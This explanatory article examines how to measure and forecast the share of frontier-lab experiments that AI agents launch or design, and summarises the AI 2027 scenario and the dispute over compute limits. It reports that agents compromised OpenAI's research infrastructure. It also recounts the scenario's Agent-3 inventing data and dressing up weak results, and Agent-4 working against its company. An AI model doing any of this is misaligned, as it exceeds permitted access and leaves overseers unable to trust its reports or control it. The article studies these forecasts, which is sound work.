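# Forecasts of the share of frontier-lab experiments designed and launched by AI agents

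## What counts as an experiment designed or launched by an agent

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models and improve them largely by running experiments. A researcher tests an idea for training or adjusting a model by running it on a computing cluster and comparing the result with the current method's. Labs now give part of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and a job scheduler (the program that queues work on a cluster).

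Lab leaders and outside forecasters have predicted that agents will run most of these experiments and, in some versions of the prediction, choose them too. The prediction matters because of a possible feedback loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems could find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements. The same paper lists factors that could weaken the loop, above all scarce computing power.

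No lab appears to have published the fraction of its experiments that agents submit. Labs do publish related measures, such as lines of code, agent running time and ratings of how far AI has taken over a task. How much these support a forecast depends on what "designed" and "launched" mean, and in practice an agent may do one without the other.

An experiment is a run or planned set of runs on a cluster, meant to answer a research question about a model or training method. A job is one unit of work that a person or program submits to the cluster. An experiment may take one job or several hundred.

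### One experiment, from idea to result

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that a training set contains too many near-identical web pages and wonders whether stricter filtering would produce a better model for the same amount of computing.

Choosing that question over the fifty others the team might pursue is the step people most often claim for themselves. Researchers call this skill "research taste". For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who saw engineering tasks as easier to automate than coming up with ideas. An agent can still do some of this work, such as reading past results and proposing and ranking candidate questions. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human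 experts. But picking the better of two given ideas is much easier than noticing the duplicates problem in the first place.

Next the researcher designs a comparison to answer the question. Suppose she chooses small models of two sizes, with no filter and with three strengths of filter, and trains each combination twice from different random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance. That makes sixteen jobs. She also fixes the score she will use to compare the models. An agent can draft such a plan from a sentence or two, but it can draft a bad one just as easily. For example, it might overlook that a stricter filter leaves less data, so the models no longer train on equal amounts.

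Somebody then writes the filter and the training configuration, which is the step where agents are strongest. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google.

Submission only requires sending the scheduler a command sixteen times, with the code version, the number of processors and a time limit. An agent with a terminal and valid credentials can do this as well as a person can. If an agent can't submit a run, the reason will usually be a lack of permission rather than skill. The launch is therefore the easiest step to count, but its automation is about the least informative.

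Someone monitors the jobs while they run, because machines fail and a model's error can suddenly shoot up. For large runs, this is tricky and involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI systems do it. When an agent restarts a crashed run, it submits a new job, so a naive count will include the restart as another agent launch.

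The last step is reading the results. Agents can already draw the plots and check the numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. But reading results leads directly to choosing the next question. If an agent looks at the sixteen scores and queues a seventeenth job at a filter strength nobody had mentioned, it has done some design work, though only a little.

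An agent can therefore replace a person in some part of each of these steps, but not equally well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Those users came from many occupations, so the finding is only indirect evidence about research staff at a lab. A more recent report gives reason for caution about handing over whole jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed it on 17 November 2026, and in it the institute tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work and found that none met its standard for an employee.

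### Three shares and an invented example

Because an agent may do some steps of an experiment and a person others, the share can be measured in at least three ways. The share by launches is the fraction of jobs that agents submitted. The share by compute is the fraction of experiment computing time used by jobs that agents submitted. The share by design is the fraction of experiments whose question and set-up an agent chose.

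Here is an example with invented numbers. In one month the people at a lab submit 1,000 jobs, which use 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the usual chip for this work, running for one hour). Agents submit 3,000 jobs, which use 100,000 GPU-hours. Of the agents' jobs, 300 test ideas that the agents chose themselves, and the other 2,700 carry out what people asked for. For simplicity let every job be its own experiment, and let people test only their own ideas. Then the agents' share is

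- 3,000 of 4,000 jobs, or 75%, by launches;
- 100,000 of 500,000 GPU-hours, or 20%, by compute;
- 300 of 4,000 experiments, or 7.5%, by design.

A press officer could correctly announce that agents run three quarters of this lab's experiments, even though people still decide on more than nine tenths of them.

The gap between agents' 75% share of launches and their 20% share of compute comes entirely from job size. In the example, a human job averages 400 GPU-hours and an agent job about 33, a twelfth as much. Agents launch three times as many jobs as people, so they use about a quarter as much compute as people do, or 20% of the total. If that size difference held, agents would need about 92% of launches to reach half the compute. It might not hold, because a lab that trusted its agents with small tests would presumably try them on larger ones.

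Measures of code output can be inflated in the same way. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Similarly, an agent can submit a hundred tiny tests that no person would have bothered to run. Some may be useful, but in a count of launches each counts the same as a month-long training run. Weighting experiments by compute is better, since processors are scarce and using them for one experiment means giving up another use. But compute still measures the resources used, not the value of the result, and a small test that rules out a bad idea early can be worth more than the large run it prevents.

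The denominators of all three shares also change as agents are adopted. A reader's comment on the Redwood Research blog called "fraction of work done by AIs" a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. That is too harsh for a measure of who does what, but it is a good reason not to read 75% as "agents replaced three quarters of the researchers' work". If people at the invented lab submitted 1,500 jobs a month before agents arrived and 1,000 now, agents replaced at most 500 of the old jobs and added about 2,500 that nobody used to run.

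### Cases that the definitions have to settle

Suppose a researcher tells an agent to try every combination of ten learning rates and twenty batch sizes (two settings that govern how a model trains), and the agent submits 200 jobs. The agent launched all 200 experiments but designed none of them, because the researcher chose both the question and the grid of settings. If she had written only "find good settings", the agent would have chosen the grid, but the design would still count as hers, because under the definition above an agent must choose both the question and the grid.

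Sweeps like this one distort the share more through the choice of unit. If 2,600 of the agents' 3,000 jobs at the invented lab came from 13 sweeps of 200 jobs each, all at a person's request, and the other 400 were single-job experiments, then the agents submitted 413 experiments against the people's 1,000. Counted in experiments rather than jobs, the agents' share of launches drops from 75% to 29%, although the work run on the cluster is the same. Their share by design rises from 7.5% to 21%, because the same 300 agent-chosen ideas are divided by a much smaller total. A published figure that did not state its unit would be almost impossible to interpret.

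Human approval makes it harder to say who designed or launched an experiment. Suppose an agent writes a plan and a person approves it with one click. If the agent then submits the jobs, the agent launched them. If the click itself submits them, the scheduler's log will name a person who may not have read the plan. Who designed the experiment depends largely on what the person could have done and did. Someone who picks one plan out of ten has in effect chosen the question, unlike someone who accepts the only plan on offer without changing it. Chan and colleagues propose a survey on high-stakes decisions that makes roughly this distinction, with separate answers for options that AI generated and humans chose from, and for AI recommendations that people adopted "without significant modification". Rejection rates would also help, because a person who turns down half the plans is making decisions,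 while one who approves four hundred in a row at two seconds each probably isn't.

When a subagent (an agent that another agent assigned part of a task) submits a job, the share by launches should count it as an agent's job, however long the chain of agents is. This follows the definition above, which goes by the immediate submitter. The alternative is to trace each job back to whoever made the original request. In a lab where every chain starts with a person's instruction and everyone works through an agent, tracing would put the agents' share at zero, while counting by immediate submitter could put it near 100%. The share by launches can therefore be high even if people direct everything.

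Labs can also automate jobs without AI, for instance with a script that tests the latest version of a model every night on a timer. Such a script is neither an agent nor a person. If the invented lab also had 4,000 script jobs a month, counting them would lower the agents' share of launches from 75% to 37.5%, although agents would still submit three jobs for every one that a person submits. It is cleaner to report scripts separately and leave them out of the share, even if an agent wrote the script, because no agent decides anything when the timer goes off. An agent that devised the nightly test would get credit under design.

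### How far away is one half?

Forecasts often give a date for the crossover, meaning the point at which the agents' share of experiments passes 50% on a stated measure.

The arithmetic is short. If agents submit a share s of all jobs today, the ratio of agent launches to human launches is s/(1−s), and the crossover comes when that ratio reaches 1. Suppose the ratio doubles every d months. After t months it is s/(1−s) × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for t gives

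t = d × log₂((1−s)/s).

At a share of 5%, the ratio is 1 to 19. Reaching a ratio of 1 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is roughly 17 months at four months per doubling.

Under these assumptions the share is about 10% after four months, 30% after a year and 77% after two years. A straight line through the first four months would wrongly put the crossover more than three years away. Errors in the starting share have a fairly small effect. If the true figure today is 2.5% and not 5%, the crossover comes about four months later, which is one doubling time. Errors in d change the time to the crossover proportionally, so a doubling time of six months gives about 25 months instead of 17.

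In the formula, d is the doubling time of the ratio of agent launches to human launches, not of the number of agent launches. If agent launches double every four months and human launches double every twelve, the ratio doubles every six. If people launch fewer jobs as they delegate more, the ratio grows faster than the number of agent launches.

Each measure has its own crossover date. With a four-month doubling time, the invented lab, at 75% by launches, passed that crossover a little over six months ago. By compute it has two doublings to go, or eight months. Two forecasters could therefore give dates more than fourteen months apart for the same lab with the same growth, because one counted jobs and the other counted compute. The share by design, at 7.5%, would take about fourteen and a half months at the same pace, but there is no good reason to expect the same pace. Submitting jobs needs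 access to the scheduler, while choosing good questions needs taste, and the two may improve at quite different rates.

Assuming a constant doubling time is convenient, but it is a poor assumption in several situations. When the starting share is very small, early growth may only reflect the rollout of a new tool to staff who had none. A rule can also stop the growth. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that on 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. Computing time for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outcomes) fell sharply. OpenAI does not report who had submitted the affected jobs, but an agents' share that had doubled steadily through June would have been unlikely to keep doubling during such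 a disruption.

Compute is more strictly limited than launches, because a cluster has a fixed number of processors, while agents can launch more jobs by making each one smaller. For agents at the invented lab to reach half of the 500,000 GPU-hours, they would have to take 150,000 away from people, or the lab would have to buy more machines. A lab's rules may also cap the agents' share. If a lab requires a person to submit its largest runs, and those runs use 60% of experiment compute, the agents' share of compute can never reach one half, even if the formula predicts that it will.

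The formula can also underestimate the share, which may jump if a better model becomes reliable enough for a whole class of experiments at once. The formula is a reasonable first guess for forecasts over a few months, but over two or three years it is mostly useful for identifying the assumptions behind someone else's forecast.

### Epoch AI's phases and levels

A job count cannot show which parts of the research the agents have taken on. For that one needs a list of the parts, and the most developed one comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is far too coarse for this purpose; one listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which covers nearly everything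 such a person does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list of over sixty tasks, which its staff drew up from existing literature and brainstorming and grouped into six phases. OpenAI, which has used the list to sort its own agents' output, spells the phases out:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
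- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployments, outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions

The filtering experiment passes through all six phases. The researcher's choice of question belongs to Decide and her sixteen-job comparison to Design, so the share by design, as defined above, spans two phases. Launching belongs to Run, which Epoch AI divides into monitoring runs, keeping hardware healthy, and keeping models available to users. None of these headings is specifically for submitting a job, which fits with how little work it takes.

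The word "design" in the list is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues, who roughly follow Owen's earlier account of the research process, count writing and debugging code as part of designing experiments, while Epoch AI puts code under Build. An agent that codes somebody else's idea has therefore helped design the experiment only in Chan and colleagues' sense. A statement such as "agents now design most of our experiments" could be true in that sense and badly misleading in Epoch AI's.

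Epoch AI's staff also rated how much current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which labels the levels AL0 to AL5. The table shortens Epoch AI's wording and illustrates what each level could look like in the filtering experiment.

| Level | AI's part in the task | In the filtering experiment |
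|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | The researcher does everything |
| AL1 | Marginal: lookups, brainstorming, polishing text | AI explains an error message |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while the human drives and reviews everything | AI drafts the filter; the researcher finishes it and submits the jobs |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close human direction | AI writes the code and submits the sixteen jobs she specified |
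| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while the human supervises, corrects and approves | She asks whether stricter filtering helps; AI plans, runs and reports |
| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | AI notices the duplicates, tests a filter and acts on the result |

At AL3 the agent already submits every job, so a lab could reach 100% by launches with no task at AL4 and a share by design of zero. Inferring from AL4 that the agent designed the experiment is also risky. At AL4 the agent works from "a high-level ask", so when somebody has requested an experiment, the question still comes from a person. AL4 means that the agent proposes the question and a person approves it only when the rated task is a decision, such as which experiment to run next. A single average over all sixty-odd tasks would therefore be a poor measure of design,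 and the separate levels for Decide and Design would be more useful.

The definition of the top level, AL5, has shifted slightly in use. Epoch AI's wording allows "little or no human involvement". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reporting on Anthropic's version, describes AL5 more strictly, as AI operating without a human in the loop. An agent whose work a person glances at once a week might meet Epoch AI's definition but would not meet the one Mint describes.

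Epoch AI says that its ratings are subjective and that the list is a first attempt. It also warns that the list describes how humans do research today. Future systems might make progress in very different ways, or might drop some tasks altogether, such as writing a memo for colleagues. A share of tasks would then rise or fall for reasons that had little to do with who was running the experiments.

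### What the proposed metrics would and would not capture

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the consequences of that automation. They include benchmark scores, staff surveys, headcounts and the share of spending that goes to computing. None measures what share of experiments people and agents each submit, though four come close.

The paper's nearest metric is number 12, the distribution of compute usage. A lab would record how much compute goes to each activity, including experiments, large training runs, serving customers, and running its own agents. To collect the data, the paper suggests software that tags each job submitted to a cluster by purpose. A further tag for who submitted the job would be enough to calculate agents' share of experiments, by number of launches or by compute, but somewhat surprisingly the paper doesn't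 propose one. Without that tag the metric can mislead, because the compute that agents run on differs from the compute their experiments use. An agent might run for an hour on a handful of processors and then launch a job that occupies a thousand.

Metric 14 is a list of the actions that AI systems may take, with the level of human approval that each requires. One of the paper's examples is starting a training run. Such a list would show whether agents can launch experiments without approval, and on what terms, but not how often they do. Chan and colleagues also note that practice may differ from the written rules, because exceptions may be easy to get and "human approval could be perfunctory", as in the one-click case.

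Metric 7 comes closest to measuring design. It surveys AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch or scale up a training run and how to divide computing power among teams, where research taste matters most. But the survey would mostly leave out the small experiments that make up the bulk of any launch count. The answers would also be subjective, and the paper suggests that respondents may have reputational reasons to understate AI's role.

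Metric 8 would use software to track how researchers spend their days. Its categories include designing experiments, running and monitoring them, and reviewing AI output. If researchers steadily spent fewer hours running experiments and more hours on review, that would be good evidence that agents were taking over the launches. However, the metric only measures people's time, which could also shift because the company changed its priorities.

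The paper's general warnings also apply to the three shares. Most of the metrics lag behind events. Companies might define categories differently, or understate automation for fear of government intervention. The shares may also be far from proportional to the pace of progress, since agents could do nearly everything while one human activity, such as setting the research direction, still limited the pace. Automating that activity might then speed up research dramatically but barely change the share by launches. This is perhaps the best argument for also measuring the share by design, although it is much the hardest of the three to log.

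Outsiders cannot currently compute any of these shares. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and found that outside knowledge depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Inside access only partly solves this problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could share its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

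## AI 2027: agents take over research work during 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published 3 April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which agents take over the research of a leading American AI lab. The lab, OpenBrain, is fictional to avoid singling out a real company, and in the scenario its rivals are three to nine months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, who wrote the supplement on computing power. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more readable.

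A note added in November 2025 to the online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains that the year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be years later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland's median for the coding milestone that the story places in March 2027 was 2030. The authors also thought that the advances of 2027 might plausibly come up to five times slower or faster. By December 2025, using the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they expected full automation of coding about three to five years later than their original model had predicted.

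### Who runs the experiments, month by month

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's researchers work with a model called Agent-1 in early 2026 and make algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, but excludes gains from buying more chips. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at even simple tasks that take a long time. AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. People still run the research, and the savvier ones find ways to automate the routine parts of their work, which could well include launching experiments.

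In AI 2027, improved versions of Agent-1 can double the pace of progress by January 2027, and their successor, Agent-2, can triple it. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, which AI 2027 defines as designing and implementing experiments. Its research taste only matches the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists, so about three quarters of them would choose better experiments. Every researcher comes to manage a team of agents.

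AI 2027 counts choosing which experiments to run as taste rather than design. So in the earlier filtering example, Agent-2 would design the sixteen jobs, but a person would probably be the one to suspect the duplicates.

In March 2027 thousands of Agent-2 copies help to produce Agent-3, a "superhuman coder". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the story, defines this milestone. With 5% of its compute, the lab must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the lab's top coder. The definition covers implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Several copies work together as one coder. A note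 by Kokotajlo and colleagues puts the number at roughly eight, which would make only 25,000 coders, so the figures are rough.

All this labor makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage the agents, partly because research taste has proved difficult to train. It takes a long time to find out whether a research decision was good, and there is less training data on such decisions.

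The March date rests largely on a trend that METR measured. The length of coding tasks that AI can handle, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 calculates that if the trend continues to speed up, AI could by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person years. It then adjusts for the differences between METR's tasks and real work.

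Supervising Agent-3 becomes a problem in April. Before its honesty training, it sometimes uses statistical tricks to make unimpressive results look exciting, and sometimes it invents data. People need several days to check one day of its work, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 help. Under these conditions, people could easily end up approving experiments with one click, without properly reviewing them.

The June entry has the most detail on what people still do. OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments, including huge numbers of small ones every day. The agents have their own subdivisions and managers, and results go up the chain. Human researchers no longer write code. They give high-level feedback and spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the agents have found. When they have an idea, the agents often respond at once with a report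 that they tested it in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Even so, research would slow by 50% without the humans. The multiplier in June is 10, so it would presumably be about 5 with agents working alone.

People lose this remaining role over the summer. By August the multiplier is 25, and the scenario reaches its next milestone, an AI that matches the best human researchers at every mental task in AI research. In September each copy of a new model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and its human staff relate to them much as a board of directors relates to a company. In October, after signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, some researchers ask for a halt to all internal use of it. The safety team had earlier proposed going back to Agent-3, so agents would probably have kept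 launching most of the experiments even after a halt.

### The crossover dates that the story implies

None of the entries up to October 2027 gives the percentage of experiments that agents submit or choose. The *Compute Forecast* supplement (Dean, 2025) divides the lab's compute by purpose, not by who submitted the jobs, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's supplement estimates how fast research goes. Readers therefore have to infer any crossover date.

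For launches, the most useful passage is one in which Kokotajlo and Lifland split research into two activities. Experiment selection means having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. Experiment implementation means coding up, running and monitoring the experiments, and a superhuman coder is as good at this as the best people. Getting from here to a date takes some assumptions:

- running an experiment includes submitting its jobs;
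- OpenBrain gives its agents permission to submit them;
- people hand over a task once agents do it about as well as they do.

On these assumptions, agents submit nearly all jobs from March 2027, but the crossover requires only half. Suppose a researcher in January 2027 still submits as many jobs herself as she did before she had agents. Her agents pass 50% once they submit more jobs than she does, and even two or three agents that can implement experiments almost as well as an expert would very likely do that.

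The date could easily be earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at a lab, in which each team does one small-scale training run a week and its members do tiny warm-up runs in between to debug their code. If a team did 20 warm-up runs a week (an invented number) and agents submitted only those, agents would account for 20 of 21 launches, or 95%, even though a person still submitted the main run. Agent-1 could plausibly handle warm-up runs in 2026. One early reader thought the scenario's speed-ups were somewhat too optimistic but still expected agents at about the level of Agent-1 to automate a good deal of coding work, including running miscellaneous experiments.

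The implied crossover therefore falls some time in 2026 when measured by the number of launches, with January 2027 as a cautious latest date. It would come later when measured by compute, probably between January and March 2027, if people hand over the larger runs to agents last.

The March milestone is too early a date for agents taking over experiment design. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture elite human scientists in March managing large teams of agents that "rapidly execute on their research vision". By June the agents have already tested many of the ideas that people bring them, so the agents must be choosing many questions themselves.

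The number of experiments also makes it hard to believe that people choose half of them. Dean gives the lab an average of 9 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia processor) in the second quarter of 2027 and assigns 21% of them to experiments. That is about 318 million GPU-hours a week, enough for 318,000 experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours each. In early 2027, the group that knows Agent-2's full capabilities includes 200 OpenBrain researchers. If those 200 people chose half of June's experiments, each would have to pick nearly 800 a week. With ten times as many researchers, each would still have to pick almost 80.

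If every experiment counts equally, the crossover in experiment design comes between March and June 2027. This estimate depends on experiment size, because people could choose every experiment at a lab that ran a few thousand large ones a week. It also depends on how to treat the "high-level feedback" that people still give in June. If telling the agents to work on memory, for example, counts as setting the question for every experiment under that instruction, the crossover comes in August or September, when people's instructions stop mattering.

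Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the delay between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, a reasonable stand-in for the gap between fully automating experiment launches and fully automating experiment design. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for the superhuman researcher is July 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to March 2028. They give a 15% chance that there is no gap, because the first superhuman coder may also have excellent research taste. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median gap of between six and seven months, with a range extending to about two years.

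Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the four-month median from an estimate of how long people without AI help would need to get from one milestone to the next. They guess four years if there is a gap at all, with a range of 1.5 to 10 years. They then speed this up by the progress multiplier, which rises from 5 to 25 between the milestones. Four years of work takes almost ten months at 5 times normal speed and about two months at 25 times, so the result falls between the two. If the multiplier stayed at 2, the same work would take two years. The story's date for handing design over to agents is therefore no more reliable than its estimate of how much agents speed up research, and compute is the main limit on that speedup.

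### How compute limits the number of experiments

Suppose a lab has 10 million GPU-hours a week for experiments and each experiment uses 1,000 (both figures are invented). The cluster can run 10,000 experiments a week, whoever submits them. With 200,000 agents, that is one experiment a week for every 20 agents. If the lab doubled its agents to 400,000, it would be one for every 40.

If the cluster is already full, agents can raise their share of experiments only by displacing people's runs or by making their own runs smaller. Suppose people launch 9,000 of 10,000 equally sized experiments and agents launch the other 1,000. Agents could reach half by displacing 4,000 human runs. If they instead made their own runs a tenth as large, they could launch 53% of experiments but would still use only 10% of the compute.

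OpenBrain has much more room than this. The table shows how Dean expects a leading lab to divide its compute. The experiment compute column is his totals multiplied by his percentages.

| Period | Total compute (H100-equivalents) | Share for experiments | Experiment compute | Share for running research agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 4% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2025 | 1 million | 5% | 50,000 | 3% |
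| 2026 | 4 million | 6% | 240,000 | 4% |
| Early 2027 | 7 million | 14% | 980,000 | 6% |
| Late 2027 | 15 million | 35% | 5.25 million | 6% |

In early 2027 the experiment compute is about 165 million GPU-hours a week, 16 times as much as in the invented lab. That is enough for 165,000 experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours each, or nearly one a week for each of the 200,000 copies of Agent-3. But each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so it would do at least 30 weeks' worth of human thinking between these small results. If each experiment took 100,000 GPU-hours, the lab could run only about 1,650 a week, or one for roughly every 120 copies.

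Because experiment compute is scarce, the share of compute for running agents stops at 6% in the table while the share for experiments keeps growing. Dean reasons that a larger share for agents would add research labor, which the lab already has in abundance, and leave less compute for experiments. He labels this part of his supplement a best guess, not an informed forecast, and some of its details differ from the story. For example, he has 300,000 copies running in early 2027, while the story has 200,000.

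Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the same limit when they estimate the speed-up from a superhuman coder. They suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster, while waiting for experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to do next hardly speed up and so become the bottleneck. They then estimate how much more research a lab could do with its processors if coding took almost no time.

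| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| The lab can concentrate compute on its most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Projects find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| The lab loses less compute to bugs and to runs that nobody watches | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Agents are copies of one another and share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

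The largest factor is that faster coding would let a lab's best team use more compute. A lab that normally gives this team 20% of its compute could give it everything, but the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the processors would sit idle or do something unimportant while people wrote the next piece of code. With agents that write the code almost instantly, the team could go about 5 times as fast. Agents could also reduce wasted compute. According to AI 2027, even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. An agent could notice a failure within minutes and stop the run.

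The factors multiply to a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland round this to 5, and the story uses 4. The gains come from using processors better, not from running more experiments of the same size. Some of these gains would still increase the number of launches considerably, since a lab can run more experiments if they are smaller or if an agent stops failing ones early.

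The individual factors are guesses. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the method to the superhuman researcher, it gave a multiplier of 417, which they thought was too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to doubt the estimate of 5 as well. That estimate could also be too low, because the method ignores any help a superhuman coder would give with choosing experiments.

For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys instead. If everyone at a lab worked 30 times as fast on the same cluster, they would have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present pace with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research depends more on compute, and then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Multiplying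 30 by 22% gives a speedup of about 7. They then adjusted for having more workers, for making all of them as good as the best, and for the loss of diversity, which brought the speedup to 26, close to the 25 they adopted.

### The dispute over how tightly compute binds

Researchers who build economic models of AI progress disagree about this limit, and much of their disagreement concerns a quantity called r. It is the number of times the value of the AIs' own labor doubles when the total research effort ever spent on AI software doubles. If r is 2, one doubling of effort makes that labor four times as valuable. If r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next, even without more processors, but if r is below 1, progress slows.

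Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiment compute and data. Even if r started above 1, they would expect it to fall below 1 soon after software began to improve itself, so that the total efficiency gain would be less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland connect this view with Epoch AI's economic model GATE. Tom Davidson, who published an economic model of AI takeoff in 2023, had a best guess for r of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own assumptions imply an r of about 4.

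AI 2027 defends the higher figure by objecting to how Davidson measures progress. He looks mainly at efficiency, meaning how much less compute today's methods need to match an older system. This leaves out abilities that the older methods could hardly have reached with any amount of compute. AI 2027 draws an analogy to Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the top chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities, but AI 2027 argues that this is not enough.

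The argument supports a higher r but doesn't establish how much higher. The figure of 4 comes from an intuitive guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years of research effort to reach AI that matches the median researcher at the lab, and five more years of human work to match the best. Going from ten years to fifteen is about 0.6 of a doubling, while the value of the labor rises about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 divided by 0.6 is roughly 4. They also show that if the second step took ten years instead of five, r would be 2.3. They accept that experiment compute matters but still expect r to stay well above 1.

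Some critics apply Amdahl's law, from computer science, to AI research. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research as a whole can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that agents could also speed up progress by choosing better experiments. If the experiments are N times as valuable, progress is N times as fast, even if the cluster runs no more of them.

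AI 2027 bases its claim that the choice of experiments matters this much on a survey of eight of its authors' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The survey asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people than if everyone were at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for research taste alone. Eight friends' answers to a hypothetical question are thin evidence, but they fit with the very high pay that labs offer their top researchers, which AI 2027 also mentions.

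Better choice of experiments can explain the speedup in September 2027 but not in March, because it requires agents with better research taste than people, and Agent-3 lacks that when it first becomes a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that with compute as the bottleneck, a multiplier above about 25 requires a superhuman process for choosing experiments and learning from them. In Dean's table of research progress, the multiplier rises from 4 in early 2027 to 2,000 at the end of the year. None of that rise comes from additional chips, because the multiplier compares research with and without AI on the same hardware.

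If Erdil and Barnett are right about compute, agents could still submit nearly every job on a full cluster, because having agents launch the jobs requires no extra processors. People might then keep choosing the research questions for years. Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI research may need such a broad set of abilities that labs automate it only after much ordinary work has been automated, which would delay agents both in launching experiments and in choosing the questions. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the opposite order, since labs have strong incentives to automate their own research first, can easily get data on it, and need mostly cognitive skills for it. They also note that coding was already among the jobs most exposed to automation when they wrote.

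### Whether the training would produce Agent-2

The disputes over r and Amdahl's law concern what happens after agents become excellent at implementing experiments. An early reader of the scenario questioned a step before that, predicting that a system trained like Agent-2 wouldn't have the skills AI 2027 lists. The same reader found Agent-1's abilities very plausible and didn't rule out that labs in early 2027 would be on a path to automating their research.

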